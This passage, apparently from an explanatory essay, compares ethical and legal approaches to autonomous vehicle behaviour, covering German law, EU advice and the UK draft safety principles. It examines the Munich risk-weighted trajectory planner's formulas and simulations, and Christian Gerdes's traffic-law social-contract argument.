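In its notes on the bill, the government credits the ethics commission, but this clause omits the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people. The clause doesn't directly address whether a car may hit one person to spare five, though the aim of reducing harm suggests that it may. The notes add that such programming must respect the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, which the commission took as a reason against hitting one person to spare others.

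The bill is clearer about ordinary driving. A driverless car must obey traffic rules, and if it could continue only by breaking one, it must put itself in a safe state, which a committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, defined as stopping in the safest place possible. The car then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to allow it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the car must not carry it out. A similar requirement might have kept the Waymo car in Austin from passing the school bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer, if the car's own software had recognised the danger.

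Few cars have had to follow these rules so far. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, reports that neither driverless cars nor cars that drive themselves with a human ready to take over had reached Germany's roads in significant numbers by May 2026. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced that they would drop the second kind because it was expensive and few customers wanted it. Many cities were testing driverless vehicles for public transport, and some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis that year.

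### European advice and a British standard

A group of experts convened by the European Commission took a broader approach. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), makes 20 recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. The group treated dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk, and wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have a similar level of protection to other road users. It also asked regulators to consider when a self-driving car might be allowed to break a traffic rule. The Commission published the report as independent advice, so no manufacturer has to follow it. The report's main advantage over the German rules is that it addresses the small risks of every trip.

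Britain is writing a statement of safety principles for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish the statement and consider it when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

In the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government proposes ten principles and sets the standard at the minimum the Act allows. It argues that a higher standard would be hard to define and delay the benefits. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full system of regulation to be in place by late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport*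 (2026).

The British draft describes how a self-driving car should behave, such as by anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and being considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. It has no rule for choosing between victims. It is a better standard for judging the Santa Monica collision than Waymo's simulated driver, because a careful driver would have slowed for the school before any child ran out.

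The draft principle on sharing risk is weaker than the government's explanation of it. The government writes that safer roads "should not come at the expense" of any group's safety, but the principle only requires cars to avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. Suppose self-driving cars cut annual deaths from 1,600 to 1,000 while cyclist deaths rise from 100 to 105. The explanation rules this out, but the principle may allow it, depending on what a minister considers disproportionate.

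### A risk for every person on every path

None of these documents specifies which path a planner should take. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich tried to address this in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user, and sorts the paths by whether they meet basic requirements. It then picks the best-scoring path in the best available category.

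Risk is again probability multiplied by harm:

*R = p × H*

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For someone with mass *m₁* and speed *v₁*, in a collision at angle *α* with something of mass *m₂* and speed *v₂*, the change is

*Δv = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)*

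and the harm is

*H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))*

The researchers estimated the constants from American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant *c₂* depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. *H* is the probability of a serious injury.

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A planner that counts only harm to its passenger would treat this collision as nearly harmless.

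The collision probability changes from moment to moment along a path, so the planner uses the highest value of *p × H* as each person's risk. It ignores property damage and personal traits, in line with the German rules. But an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to be seriously injured in the same collision, so leaving out age makes the planner underestimate the danger to older pedestrians. The British draft specifically calls for cars to be considerate around this group.

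### Five principles

The first principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner considers a path that exceeds this limit for anyone only if no path in a better category exists. In the researchers' example, overtaking some cyclists is too risky, so the car stays behind them. If any path meets all the requirements, the planner adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and travel time. If none does, it considers only risk.

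The other four principles determine the cost of risk. For *n* road users, whose individual risks are *R₁* to *Rₙ*, the formula is

*risk cost = w₁T + w₂E + w₃M − w₁D*

- *T*, for total risk, is the average of everyone's risks: *(R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n*.
- *E*, for equality, is the average difference between two people's risks, taken over all pairs.
- *M*, for the worst-off, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1.
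- *D*, for responsibility, is a discount for people who helped to create the danger: *(r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ) / n*, where each *r* is at least 0 and less than 1.

Geisslinger and colleagues print the last formula without dividing by *n*, which is probably a slip. As printed, with five road users, a person whose *r* is 0.3 would count as 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 in the cost, so endangering her would reduce the planner's total cost. The researchers say they designed the discount to prevent this.

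Giving weight to equality can also make the planner choose a path that benefits nobody. Suppose a passenger faces a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a pedestrian 5 in 1,000. In thousandths, *T* is 3 and *E* is 4, for a sum of 7. A second path raises the passenger's risk to 3 and leaves the pedestrian's at 5, so *T* is 4 and *E* is 2, for a sum of 6. With equal weights, the planner chooses the second path. The same happens with any number of people, because raising the safest person's risk lowers *E* by twice as much as it raises *T*. Developers can avoid this by giving equality less than half the weight of total risk.

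The discount for responsibility is meant partly to deter people who would step in front of a car because they know it will stop. Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher *r*, as does a driver who is about to hit the car from behind. Drivers also get a small *r* simply because their vehicles are heavy. The researchers acknowledge that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. It would also discount the risk to a child who runs into the road, even though a child is unlikely to know how the planner assigns responsibility.

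### When total risk and the worst-off rule disagree

In this invented example, a cyclist swerves around a pothole and the car can't stop behind her. If it squeezes past in its lane, it has a 1% chance of hitting her, with a harm of 0.8. If it crosses the centre line, it has a 2% chance of hitting an oncoming car, with a harm of 0.35 to its own passenger and to the other driver. The risks are in thousandths:

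| | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total risk | Average difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 4.7 | 0.35 |

A planner that minimises total risk squeezes past the cyclist. One that follows the worst-off rule crosses the line, whether it compares people's risks (8 against 7) or their possible harms (0.8 against 0.35). The equality rule also slightly favours crossing.

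With equal weights and *γ* at 1, the planner crosses the line solely because of the worst-off term. In thousandths, that term adds 800 to the cost of squeezing past and 350 to the cost of crossing, while the average risks are only 2.7 and 4.7. The term is much larger than the others because it leaves out probability. Raising *γ* shrinks it, but the planner would squeeze past only once *γ* reached about 30.

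If the chance of hitting the cyclist were one in a million instead of one in 100, the worst-off term would be the same. The car would still cross the line and expose two people to a 2% chance of a crash to spare her almost no risk. Under a worst-off rule based on risk, the car would squeeze past her instead, because her risk would be close to zero, while the other two would each face a risk of 7 if it crossed the line.

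A maximum acceptable risk could settle the original case without any weighing. A limit of 7.5 in 1,000 would rule out squeezing past but allow crossing. A limit of 5 in 1,000 would rule out both, so the planner would go back to the risk formula.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The researchers tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were dangerous situations designed by hand. The researchers compared their planner with a selfish one that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. All four terms were supposed to have equal weights, but the researchers left responsibility out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

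Among the 100 highest risks for each group, both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one for everybody. The ethical planner put its own car at slightly more risk than the selfish planner did, but it greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

This is good evidence that a car can protect others while adding little risk for its passengers, at least by the planner's own estimates. But the main benefit that Geisslinger and colleagues claim for vulnerable road users didn't appear in the simulated crashes, where total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. They attribute the discrepancy to errors in estimating risk and to the small number of crashes, and both explanations are plausible.

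The researchers do not set the real weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They want all road users to agree on them, but also suggest that different countries or even individuals might choose their own. Individual choice would bring back the problem of the ethical knob, since the car's owner would decide how much risk a stranger bears.

Later planners vary whose point of view the car takes. The 2025 Delft planner, which weighed the reasons of a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist, scores how well those reasons are satisfied instead of scoring injury. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) stays closer to the Munich approach. It notes that earlier planners usually define risk as potential harm to the automated car, and presents a planner that can switch to minimising risk from any other road user's perspective. The switch makes a large difference for cyclists, because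 a close pass that is almost harmless to a heavy car can kill a cyclist. Developers still have to decide when the car should switch.

### Traffic law as a social contract

Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, thinks a car shouldn't do this kind of calculation in a dilemma. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that traffic law and court decisions already form a social contract that defines how the car should behave. He developed the argument with people at Ford, which is using it to write requirements for its cars.

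It has three parts. Every driver owes other road users a duty of care, which normally means obeying traffic law. A car may break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. If somebody else creates the danger, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person without involving anyone else.

Suppose a cyclist suddenly enters a self-driving car's lane. The car may cross a double yellow line to avoid her if the other lane is empty. If another car is coming, the self-driving car must brake as hard as it can and stay out of the oncoming lane, even if the cyclist is more likely to die than the people in the other car. Gerdes argues that those people followed the rules and are entitled to travel safely. He adds that no car can reliably calculate who would survive, and that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably be liable.

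This settles many dilemmas without ranking anyone's life, and it clarifies the German idea of an uninvolved person. It also protects people who break the rules. Elaine Herzberg was crossing illegally, but the car would still have had to brake as hard as it could, which Uber's software did not make it do.

In the cyclist's case, however, the ban on involving others can't be absolute, because almost any swerve puts somebody at a little risk. If swerving gives an oncoming driver a one in 10,000 chance of a bruise and staying in the lane will probably kill the cyclist, few people would want the car to stay in its lane. Gerdes could reply that a duty of care requires only reasonable caution. But the car's designers would then have to specify how much risk is reasonable, and setting a maximum acceptable risk is one way to do that.

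### Where the contract gives no answer

Gerdes accepts that a mechanical failure or a falling tree can also cause a collision. If a car's brakes fail while people are crossing legally on both sides, the car must hit someone even though no one has breached a duty, and traffic law has no rule for choosing whom.

The law also leaves many choices in ordinary driving open. Both 17 mph and 10 mph were below the limit outside the school in Santa Monica, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed doesn't specify a number. Lane markings don't determine how a car between a truck and a small car should divide the risk.

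Under the contract, self-driving cars would have to obey traffic laws even where human drivers routinely break them, which is a clear but unpopular rule. Gerdes rejects the view that self-driving cars should speed because humans do. He would therefore allow neither Tesla's margin above the limit nor Waymo's rolling starts at crosswalks. He makes an exception for avoiding a collision but not for saving time, so the car behind the slow cyclist would have to wait unless a legislature changed the rule.

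British research suggests the public might accept this arrangement. For *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023), Reed, Houghton and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people about a self-driving bus and held two workshops. Workshop participants strongly suggested that such vehicles should always obey the rules of the road, while survey respondents preferred breaking a rule to causing an injury. The researchers say this difference needs more study, but both answers are compatible with Gerdes's principle of obeying the law except to prevent a collision. Participants also wanted equal protection for all road users, which fits less well with giving less weight to the risk to people who break the rules.

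The harder objection is about who made the contract. The Stanford article describes it as one we have "with other drivers", but pedestrians and cyclists are bound by it too. Reed and colleagues argue that communities had too little say in the decisions that shaped roads around cars. Gerdes's reasoning implies that Herzberg created the conflict in Tempe, although the brick paving where she crossed looked like a path.

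Legislatures can also change who counts as having caused the danger. Crossing a quiet New York street against the signal was illegal in 2024 but may have been legal a year later, though the risk to the pedestrian was the same. Gerdes's contract is therefore most persuasive where the people at risk had a fair chance to influence the law, which small children never have. Its duty to brake for everyone still protects them, and developers should keep that duty regardless of who they think is legally at fault.

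### Experts, voters and parliaments

The German commission had advantages over the Moral Machine's players. Its members spent months on the subject, questioned outside experts and gave reasons that others could criticise. They could also rule out choices based on personal traits and admit where they disagreed. Averaging voters' weights hides such disagreement.

These are good reasons to take the commission's advice, but they don't give it the right to decide. A minister chose its members. Carmakers had two seats, while no organisation represented the people most exposed to cars. Expertise also counts for less on questions such as how long passengers should wait so that a pedestrian feels safe. A philosopher can explain what is at stake but has no special knowledge of how much delay is fair.

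A vote isn't automatically fairer, because the voters may be self-selected, as the Moral Machine's players were. In Germany, experts advised and an elected parliament made the law, which makes the result more legitimate than a decision by a commission or an online poll alone. Voters can remove the politicians who passed the law, and courts can test it against the constitution. Britain is following a similar route. Its law reform commissions found that people disagreed about how safe self-driving cars should be, and recommended that a minister set the standard. The government then consulted the public and held six workshops before drafting the standard.

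German law puts human life first but doesn't specify how much risk a car may impose on a cyclist to save its passenger a minute, and the British draft sets no numerical target. Engineers therefore still choose the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. Regulators could instead set and publish the maximum, as they do speed limits, after consulting a panel with as many seats for pedestrians and cyclists as for carmakers and motorists. A cyclist who thought the maximum too high could then challenge it in public, which she can't do while it is hidden in a company's software.
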